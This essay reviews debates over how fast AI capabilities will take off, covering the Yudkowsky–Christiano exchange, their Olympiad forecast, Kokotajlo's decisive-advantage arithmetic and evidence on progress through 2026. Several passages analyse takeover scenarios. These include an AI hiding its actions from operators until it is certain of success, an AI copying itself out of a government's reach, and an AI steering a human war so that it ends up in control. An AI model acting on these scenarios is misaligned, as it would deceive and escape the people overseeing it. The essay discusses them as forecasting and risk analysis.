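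The most famous of the old arguments, recursive self-improvement, supports only the explosion. The argument is that a machine as good as its designers could rapidly improve itself, but this doesn't explain how people would get to such a machine. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates this with a diagram from *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom drew a steady line that suddenly bends upwards at human level and bends again at crossover. The essay adds a curve that starts to bend much earlier, because AI can help with research before it can do all of it. The new curve reaches human level sooner and ends up just as steep. Bostrom's sudden bend would require a separate reason for self-improvement to go from impossible to possible all at once.

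In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel discussed the "brain in a box", a single general mind that appears in a world with little other advanced AI. He thought AGI was less likely to emerge suddenly like this than gradually. If it emerges gradually, its arrival may be less of a shock and people may have ample time to deal with the risks.

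The part about time needs another premise, because a gradual arrival gives people weaker systems to learn from but doesn't determine how long they have to learn. With Christiano's doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months, people would get plenty of warnings but very little time to act on them.

### Chimpanzees, bombs and Go

Yudkowsky answered "Takeoff speeds" section by section in September 2021. He mostly accepted that a slightly worse AI would come before a powerful one, but denied that it would have almost as much impact. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, its uranium pile was almost critical but didn't produce 95% as much power. He also asked for an example of a cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

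His favourite example was still that humans have reached the Moon, while chimpanzees have made no partial progress towards it. Christiano had already replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, so a small change could make their descendants much more useful as a side effect. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, he argued, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee would be much more useful than a real one.

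Yudkowsky thought this missed what the example shows about possible minds. Few genes separate the two species, and humans gained a vast number of abilities at once, so he concluded that some fairly small change to a brain must be able to produce such a gain, whatever evolution was selecting for. This is a good argument that such a change exists, but the forecast also requires AI developers to find it before weaker systems have transformed the economy. Yudkowsky granted that neural network training may follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution did.

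Nuclear weapons are harder for Christiano to explain, and in 2018 he called them the biggest exception to his rule. Yudkowsky still thought self-improvement would have a threshold, as a chain reaction does. But Grace lists several other unusual features of the bomb, including a newly discovered source of energy and a huge increase in spending. AI Impacts also found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although the evidence was weak. Christiano's argument is largely about what people will pay for, so the bomb may be less of an exception than it looks.

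Yudkowsky and Christiano's most useful disagreement was about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky saw it as an obvious break in the trend, produced by only a small amount of new technology. Christiano thought the jump came from a large, well-funded lab entering a field that had depended on individual programmers. He guessed that progress would look smooth if plotted against research spending, although he admitted he didn't know the details. He also thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time anyone could build AGI, so he thought nobody would be able to surprise it.

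Yudkowsky replied that companies were already spending billions on better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team of about 15 people with similar corporate backing was trying to build the same thing. A field can attract plenty of money while little of it goes to the approach that works. Christiano is right only if nobody spends $1 billion on the crucial approach before someone else has spent $100 million on it. This seems to be the most important disagreement in the exchange, and people can partly test it by looking at how closely the leading companies resemble each other.

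Christiano predicted that a graph of progress would not jump much when transformers arrived. Transformers helped, but not hugely compared with making models bigger. Yudkowsky said that a world-ending technology might also begin without a big jump on existing tasks, and then improve much faster on some task that few people cared about. That could happen, but it also means that no smooth graph could be evidence against his view.

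One of his arguments works even if every ability improves smoothly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will do nothing suspicious, because it would get caught. An AI that is certain it can hide everything may act immediately. Its ability to hide could improve gradually from 95% to 100% while its behaviour changes suddenly, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Christiano's economic forecasts don't address this. They imply that the AI would be acting among many other powerful systems, which might or might not be able to stop it.

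### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted crazy things at the end of the world and nothing unusual before it. Yudkowsky also claimed that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised gradualists. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky hadn't said beforehand what he himself expected, so the two of them looked for something to bet on.

This proved difficult. Yudkowsky named three things he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, and world output doubling in some four-year period before the end. Christiano didn't expect the first at all, and didn't expect the second until after the main danger had passed. Eventually they made public forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students try to solve six very hard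 problems.

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win a gold medal, under contest time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In November 2021, Christiano first put the probability at 4%. He raised it to 8% after going through ten years of past exam papers and noticing that four correct answers were sometimes enough for gold, but he kept 4% for solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

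Their wording differed slightly, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025 and Christiano meant before the 2025 contest. In a clarification for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the same question, Christiano called this the largest point of confusion. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, which met the gold standard and satisfied both versions. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

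The likelihood ratio compares how probable each man thought the outcome was.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

A factor of two is one bit of evidence, and Christiano had agreed in advance to give Yudkowsky one bit of credit for a gold medal. If there had been no gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit. (His original 4% would have made the ratio 4 to 1, but he had withdrawn that figure.)

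If this forecast were a fair sample of their views, someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. Someone who had favoured Christiano by 10 to 1 should still favour him by 5 to 1, and would need seven independent results like this one, including this one, to favour Yudkowsky by at least 10 to 1.

The forecast was not a very fair sample, as Christiano explained before anyone knew the result. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in automated proof, and the work had little economic value, so it barely tested his claim that progress is continuous in crowded and profitable fields. Neither man had thought about the forecast for long. One commenter suggested a factor of 1.05 instead of 2.

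Christiano still planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold, which would multiply the odds by about 2.3. He said he would raise it somewhat less if the AI won but couldn't solve the hardest problems, and both systems failed to solve the last problem.

The result is better evidence of fast progress in AI than of progress in jumps. Another commenter had put the chance of gold at 30%, and Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16%, so expecting a gold medal didn't require Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence. AI had also reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and going from silver to gold in a year is fast but roughly what continuous progress would look like.

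## Can one project gain a decisive advantage if progress is gradual?

People who expect gradual progress often conclude that no single project will get far enough ahead to take over the world. In August 2019, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this doesn't follow. For the sake of argument, he accepted a slogan he had heard from Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo called this a soft takeoff. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that even a soft takeoff would give one AI project, or one AI, the ability to dominate the world. (He worried less about the project's managers than about an AI with bad goals inside it.)

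### How big a lead is enough?

Kokotajlo guessed that, several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, he imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910 with its tanks and aircraft. He therefore thought a 30-year lead in technology had been enough for a decisive advantage, at least since the Industrial Revolution. If technology advanced ten times faster, a project could gain the equivalent of 30 years at today's pace with a three-year lead. If it advanced a hundred times faster, the project would need a lead of less than four months, and he thought leads of that length were fairly common.

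One reader objected that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, since the economy of 1910 couldn't supply them. The reader also pointed out that the United States was roughly 30 years ahead when it invaded Afghanistan, yet the invasion ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would have captured western Europe's industry before its own economy collapsed. An AI project would have a problem similar to the fuel shortage, because it would still need somebody to make any weapon it designed, however brilliant the design.

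*Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a stronger example. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks but was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition only had to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait, which is a much smaller task than dominating the world.

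### Three months at ten times the speed

The same lead in time gives a project a larger technological advantage when progress is faster. If a project is L years ahead and technology is moving s times as fast as usual, its lead equals L × s years of ordinary progress.

| Pace of progress | Value of a three-month lead | Lead needed to be 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 months | 30 years |
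| 10 times | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| 30 times | 7.5 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 25 years | 3.6 months |
| 120 times | 30 years | 3 months |

At ten times the usual pace, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of ordinary progress, which is valuable but far below Kokotajlo's threshold. The American atomic monopoly lasted longer than that and didn't lead to world domination. Kokotajlo imagined the leader's advantage narrowing to six months midway through the takeoff, which he thought would be worth 15 to 150 years of ordinary progress. At 10 to 100 times the usual pace, it would be worth 5 to 50 years, and the lower end of that range looks much less frightening.

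The calculation also depends on which kind of progress speeds up. If AI makes software research ten times faster but arms production only twice as fast, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of software research at the old pace, but only six months of arms production. A project in that position would do best with weapons that are mostly software, such as those used in cyberattacks.

### Kokotajlo's correction

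Kokotajlo later decided that he had made a big mistake by confusing being ahead in ideas with being ahead in time. He explains the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

If progress accelerates and each project relies on its own discoveries, a project with a three-month lead stays three months ahead, but the gap in capability grows. Similarly, if two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart and both accelerate, the second stays three seconds behind while the distance between them grows.

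Now suppose that most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars. They speed up together, so the distance between them hardly grows, and the second car covers it in much less time. Shared discoveries speed up competing projects in the same way. If the leader has three months' worth of secret ideas, and published research makes everybody ten times faster, the leader's rivals can catch up with those ideas in about nine days.

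To gain a decisive lead, the project therefore has to keep adding to its stock of secrets. Let h be the share of its progress that comes from discoveries it makes and keeps to itself, and suppose that rivals get everything else but make no secret discoveries of their own. After the leader has made P years' worth of ordinary progress, its lead has grown from L₀ to

Lead = L₀ + hP

If h is 10% and the project starts three months ahead, it needs about 300 years' worth of progress to get 30 years ahead. That takes 30 years at ten times the usual pace. If h is 30%, it needs about 100 years' worth, which takes ten years at ten times the pace and a little over three at thirty times. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. On this arithmetic, the takeoff would have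 to be very fast as well. (The formula leaves out any extra speed that the leader gets from its secrets, which would help it, and any secrets its rivals have, which would hurt it.)

A reader thought the correction changed the numbers but not the main claim. Kokotajlo replied that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". The reader is right that a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, but Kokotajlo had put the chance at 30% or more, and his correction removes much of the reason for that figure. He still tentatively thought such an advantage was more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, because spying and leaks would speed up less than AI research.

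### Trade, spies and coalitions

In 2019, Christiano had attacked a different part of the argument, the assumption that a leading project would keep its discoveries to itself. He argued that companies sell access to their technology and use the money to develop more, so a company that refuses to sell ends up poorer and falls behind. Kokotajlo replied that DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year and its parent company was still covering the losses, so a project could hoard its discoveries for several years. Hoarding would be harder in a very fast-growing economy, where the richest investor one year might be comparatively poor the next.

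Another participant suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI companies now operate this way, charging customers to use models that run on the companies' own computers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. A project can therefore keep its methods secret and still make money, which weakens Christiano's objection.

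Leaks are a more serious problem for the leader. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but smugglers and entrepreneurs took it abroad. Kokotajlo preferred the example of the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies had excellent access and the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb. But a spy who copies a finished AI model gets something much more useful than a blueprint. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal the main algorithms, and later the models themselves. A thief would still need enough chips to run a stolen model.

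The companies in second to tenth place could also pool their research. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would struggle to keep secrets from the leader, because a large group has more people who might leak. He also pointed out that the second to tenth most powerful countries could ally against the strongest but usually don't. He expected some projects to form alliances, resulting in two or three blocs of nearly equal strength. This is a reasonable guess, but it would leave nobody with a decisive advantage.

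### Outproducing the world

In Katja Grace's reading group in 2014, Christiano roughly estimated that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be around $10 trillion, about an eighth of the world economy at the time, so "outcompete" may overstate what the team could do.

Leading developers have become much bigger since then. The table repeats the estimate using Anthropic's $65 billion of revenue as a stand-in for its budget, though a fast-growing company may well spend more than it earns. It uses round figures for world output ($80 trillion in 2014 and $120 trillion in 2026) and world military spending ($1.8 trillion in 2014 and $3 trillion in 2026).

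| What the project has to match | Gain needed from $1 billion, 2014 | Gain needed from $65 billion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world's output | 80,000 times | about 1,850 times |
| An eighth of the world's output | 10,000 times | about 230 times |
| The world's military spending | 1,800 times | about 46 times |

The productivity gain needed to match an eighth of the world's output has fallen by a factor of more than 40, mostly because an AI company grew through ordinary sales. This makes a decisive advantage look easier to get, but the figures apply only to gains that nobody else shares. If everybody becomes 230 times as productive, Anthropic's share of the world economy stays the same.

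Anyone trying to seize power might also need much less than this. A participant in Grace's group said that a project could concentrate on a small but crucial target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano answered that a thief has to be better at theft than the rest of the world is at stopping it. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which needs a lot of people and equipment, so an economically dominant company was more likely to have many of its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict if the world were completely unprepared for it.

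The group's favourite example was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, each with millions of people, by a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spanish. Years later, Kokotajlo replied in a comment that an AI would have allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and somehow be in charge when the war ended.

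This is a good reply to anyone who measures power only by output, since the Spanish would have seemed negligible by that measure. But the Aztecs had no experience of Spain, while the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China have been watching each other for years. A project that depends on allies also risks them finding out what it is doing.

### Gaps between AI developers in late 2026

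The easiest lead to measure is the lead of closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, over open-weight models, which anybody can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

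The lag depends on the skill measured and the date. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grew by a day each day after that. On a different general index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for hacking skills. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested an earlier model and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for a previous group of open models.

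| Open-weight models compared with closed ones | Lag | Worth at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model, general ability (Raschka) | 93 days | about 2.5 years |
| Average since January 2026, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | 3.3 to 5.8 years |
| Hacking, autumn 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | 5 to 5.8 years |

The last column assumes that the lag stays the same length as progress speeds up, which Kokotajlo came to doubt. Raschka's figures for earlier models don't settle whether it does. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. These lags show no clear trend, though they should have shrunk if shared research were driving most of an acceleration.

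The leading companies seem to be closer to each other than to the open models, at least in hacking. Two of the largest jumps AISI had seen both came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If only one company had made such a jump, it might have had a useful monopoly for a while.

These comparisons cover only models that people outside the companies can test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An unreleased version of Claude was involved in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has published a figure for this gap, but it adds to the others. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months, an open model that is three months behind the public frontier is nine months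 behind the private one. If progress were ten times faster, those nine months would equal seven and a half years of progress at the usual pace.

Employees have debated whether to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only inside the companies. They are mainly worried about safety, but the effect would be close to the hoarding Kokotajlo imagined. Outsiders would find it harder to tell who was ahead or by how much. Still, two companies are in this position, so neither seems to be the only one with the most advanced unreleased models.

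### Copying and confiscation

Anthropic tried holding back a dangerous ability in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. The company gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that within five months a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had released an open-weight model with the same kind of ability. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which Zhipu's model broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

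The five months gave defenders time to fix a lot of software, and an attacker with the same head start might have done a great deal of damage. But this powerful military skill still spread in less than half a year, even though its owner was trying to restrict it.

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, also helps rivals catch up, but people disagree about how much. A US official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A company could prevent most distillation by keeping its best model private, but it would lose the revenue from that model.

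Governments can also take away a project's lead. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not offer them again until July. This was a much milder measure than the forcible confiscation Christiano had in mind in 2014, but it is evidence that a company with a lead of a few months can't ignore its own government. The order would have been much less effective against a secret model that officials didn't know about, or against an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

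### Countries in the lead

Christiano was more willing to believe that a country could get a decisive advantage. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, he agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. A large country is already a sizeable part of the world economy, so it needs to grow much less than a company does. It can also keep a secret project from running out of money by taxing everyone else's use of AI.

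Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War, and that a few months might be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. He imagines a century of military progress in less than ten years, a little over ten times the usual pace. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years, but a lead of one year would be worth only about ten.

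The United States has a big lead in hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there, compared with about 10% for China. Spies can't steal data centres the way they can quickly steal algorithms. Aschenbrenner warned that China might still catch up because it builds power stations much faster than the United States.

Nuclear weapons are the harder problem. Suppose a country can fire 300 warheads at an attacker, and the attacker can stop each one with 99% reliability. On average, three will get through, and the chance of stopping them all is only about 5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the attacker would have to stop each warhead with 99.98% reliability. Gradual improvements in missile defence may therefore bring little advantage until the defence is nearly perfect. A cyberattack on the other country's command system, however, might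 stop all 300 at once. Aschenbrenner suggests that swarms of tiny drones or better ways to find submarines could also remove the threat of retaliation.

Rivals would presumably try to prevent this. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country will sabotage any project that looks likely to give a rival complete control. The country could start by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, and later attack power supplies or bomb data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think the great powers are already in it. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but building it would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

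This would make a decisive advantage less likely if the rival knows when to act. Gradual progress gives the rival more time but makes it harder to choose a moment. Few governments would start a war because another country's AI had become 5% better, and the same reasoning applies to the next 5%. Foreign governments also know least about the companies' strongest models.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use similar reasoning against a race to superintelligence. They argue that the first country to build it would get a decisive military advantage only if the system's abilities jumped very rapidly and could overcome nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other countries could interfere or start their own projects and keep up. But a jump that rapid would also make the system especially hard to control. They conclude that if the advantage is big enough to justify racing,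 the race is likely to bring war or loss of control, and even a controlled system could end democracy in the winning country.

They therefore see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. Suppose a country values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a two-way race at 2, and holding back alone at 1. It should hold back if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race whatever it expected the other side to do. Good ways to check on the other side could make a country more confident that its rival will hold back, but they would not persuade a government that preferred to win alone.

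Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage if one country went ahead without interference, but think this unlikely. Aschenbrenner thinks a healthy lead is achievable. They disagree mostly about whether rivals can keep up or interfere in time, and progress can be gradual in either case.

### Advantages short of world domination

An AI or a government could do enormous harm without being able to dominate the world. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which is close to Bostrom's decisive advantage, from "subnuclear dominance". A country with subnuclear dominance could defeat its enemies in most conflicts, for example by crippling their infrastructure with a cyberattack, but those enemies could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

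The AI researcher Kaj Sotala proposed a lower threshold, which he called a major strategic advantage. An AI has one if its advantages are enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which he defined as serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. A single skill, such as designing a pandemic virus, could be enough, and several rival systems could have a major advantage at the same time. Any AI that could take over the world would presumably qualify, so a major advantage is at least as likely as a decisive one.

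By the time he reviewed his argument, Kokotajlo was also thinking less about decisive advantage and more about points of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome. A company might bring one about by using AI to gain control of a government through lobbying and some "skullduggery", without ever being strong enough to fight it.

Gradual progress is much less of an obstacle to these smaller advantages, because nobody has to be 30 years ahead of the rest of the world to get one. But Sotala's version can't simply replace decisive advantage in the early argument, which needed a system that nobody could correct. If a system can kill ten million people, the survivors might still be able to switch it off.

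## What has AI progress since 2020 shown about takeoff speed?

Bostrom's 2014 forecast was about what happens after machines reach human level. Nearly all the evidence since 2020 comes from before that point, or at least from before people agreed that AI had reached it. Smooth progress in these years is therefore only indirect evidence against a fast takeoff, and its strength depends on what those who predicted one expected to see before it.

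Suppose someone who expects a takeoff of days would have put the chance of smooth progress before takeoff at 50%, and someone who expects a longer one would have put it at 80%. Smooth progress then favours the longer takeoff by a factor of 1.6. A reader who had put 25% on a takeoff of days should lower that modestly, to about 17%.

### What each side expected to see

In the table, the fast and local view is mainly Yudkowsky's, and the gradual view is Hanson's and Christiano's.

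| | Fast and local | Gradual | 2020 to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of progress | A few insights, then a leap | Trends without big jumps | Trends on broad measures, with some changes of pace |
| Leaders | One project far ahead | Several close together | Several companies within months of each other |
| Budgets | A small team might be enough | Huge investment comes first | Billions of dollars |
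| AI's help with AI research | Little until self-improvement takes off | Grows bit by bit | Has grown, and is now large |
| Warning signs | Possibly none | Many | Several, some of them public |
| World economy | Ordinary growth until the end | A boom first | No boom yet |

The first five rows favour the gradual view, though they overlap. For instance, if progress depends on huge budgets, a small team is unlikely to be the sole leader.

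There are clear warning signs of a takeoff. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concludes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic has also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. But a warning in July does not rule out a takeoff lasting a few days the following year.

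The last row supports Yudkowsky's view. AI can do a good deal of expert work, but world output is still growing at about 3% a year. If superintelligence arrives in the next year or two, the takeoff will probably count as fast by Christiano's output test, even if the technical trends have been smooth.

### Task lengths, computing power and algorithms

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve to the results:

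P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI has an even chance of success. If k is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works for two hours.

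It doesn't mean that the AI can do half of every two-hour task either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models released | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth per year |
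|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Progress seems to have sped up, but the size of the change depends on which tasks are used to measure it. With the older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more were timed with people doing them, and METR estimated the times for the others.

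The measure then started to run out of hard tasks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she was calling that guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that its task set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

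In November 2026, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where the work needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

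This matters for takeoff because choosing what to research requires judgement. An AI that can write any program in an afternoon might still need people to decide which programs are worth writing.

Computing power explains some of the long trend. The amount used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and growth at the same rate would have brought the largest models to nearly 2 × 10^27 by 2026. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

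This algorithmic progress supports the intelligence explosion hypothesis more than progress through bigger machines would have, because AI researchers can improve algorithms much faster than anybody can build a power station. Still, Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and people made most of the algorithmic progress he describes.

Patel and Han tried to find out where the gains in initial training came from in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took a public model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

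The experiment probably understates the importance of new designs, many of which made it possible to train bigger models. It also leaves out everything developers do after initial training. The result could support predictions of either a faster or a slower takeoff, because automated researchers could test many ways of filtering data, but there is only so much human writing to filter.

### Smooth averages and sudden skills

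Broad measures of AI capabilities have risen fairly smoothly. The record on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 158.6 in early March 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. The biggest step from one record-holder to the next was 2.8 points, or roughly ten weeks of progress at that rate.

Bigger training runs also did not produce the leaps that some people thought possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Greenblatt judged that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

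Individual skills can improve much more suddenly than average ability. For example, if k is 1 in METR's formula, the chance of success on an eight-hour task rises from 11% to 89% as the time horizon grows from 1 hour to 64 hours. At 89 days per doubling, this takes about a year and a half.

The change is sharper for jobs with many steps. If a job has twenty steps and one mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. An employer might reasonably ignore the first system and use the second for everything, even though its success rate at each step is only nine percentage points higher.

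An abrupt gain on one task, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack, doesn't imply a jump in general ability. But smooth average progress across tasks could hide a jump in the skill that matters most for self-improvement.

AI capability has no natural unit, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, so whether these trends are smooth depends on the measure used. Test scores flatten as they approach 100%, and an index depends on how its designers combine the tests.

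El Louadi (2025) makes two mistakes in arguing, in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, that the evidence does not support an intelligence explosion. Part of the argument is that a graph of training loss to 2025 has no sudden bend, but El Louadi calculated the line from growth in computing power and a scaling law that assumes a smooth relationship, so it could not have shown an unexpected bend. OpenAI's measured loss did bend within a few months of the paper's publication. The paper also treats shrinking yearly gains on a multiple-choice exam as diminishing returns, though gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum.

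### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

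A fall of 0.156, measured in natural logarithms, means the model gives the correct next piece of text about 17% more probability on average. The earlier rate was about 2% a year. The change is striking because one would have expected a slowdown from standard scaling laws.

It doesn't mean that AI is getting smarter seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The two models had about the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149.

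Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped a lot by GPT-6.2. He cautions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces over this period, which might affect the comparison, and that the test set is small. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

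A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: the steep stretch comes mostly from a backlog of delayed improvements. In this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its initial training. When it fixed the problem, around March 2026, a single model gained the benefit of two years of ordinary human research, and the company could then use computing power it already had for several larger runs.

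The explanation fits the numbers reasonably well. Joining METR's two lines gives a fall in loss of about 0.04 a year over the whole period, roughly twice the rate before 2026. But a backlog should run out, so the next year or so of data will be a good test of the explanation.

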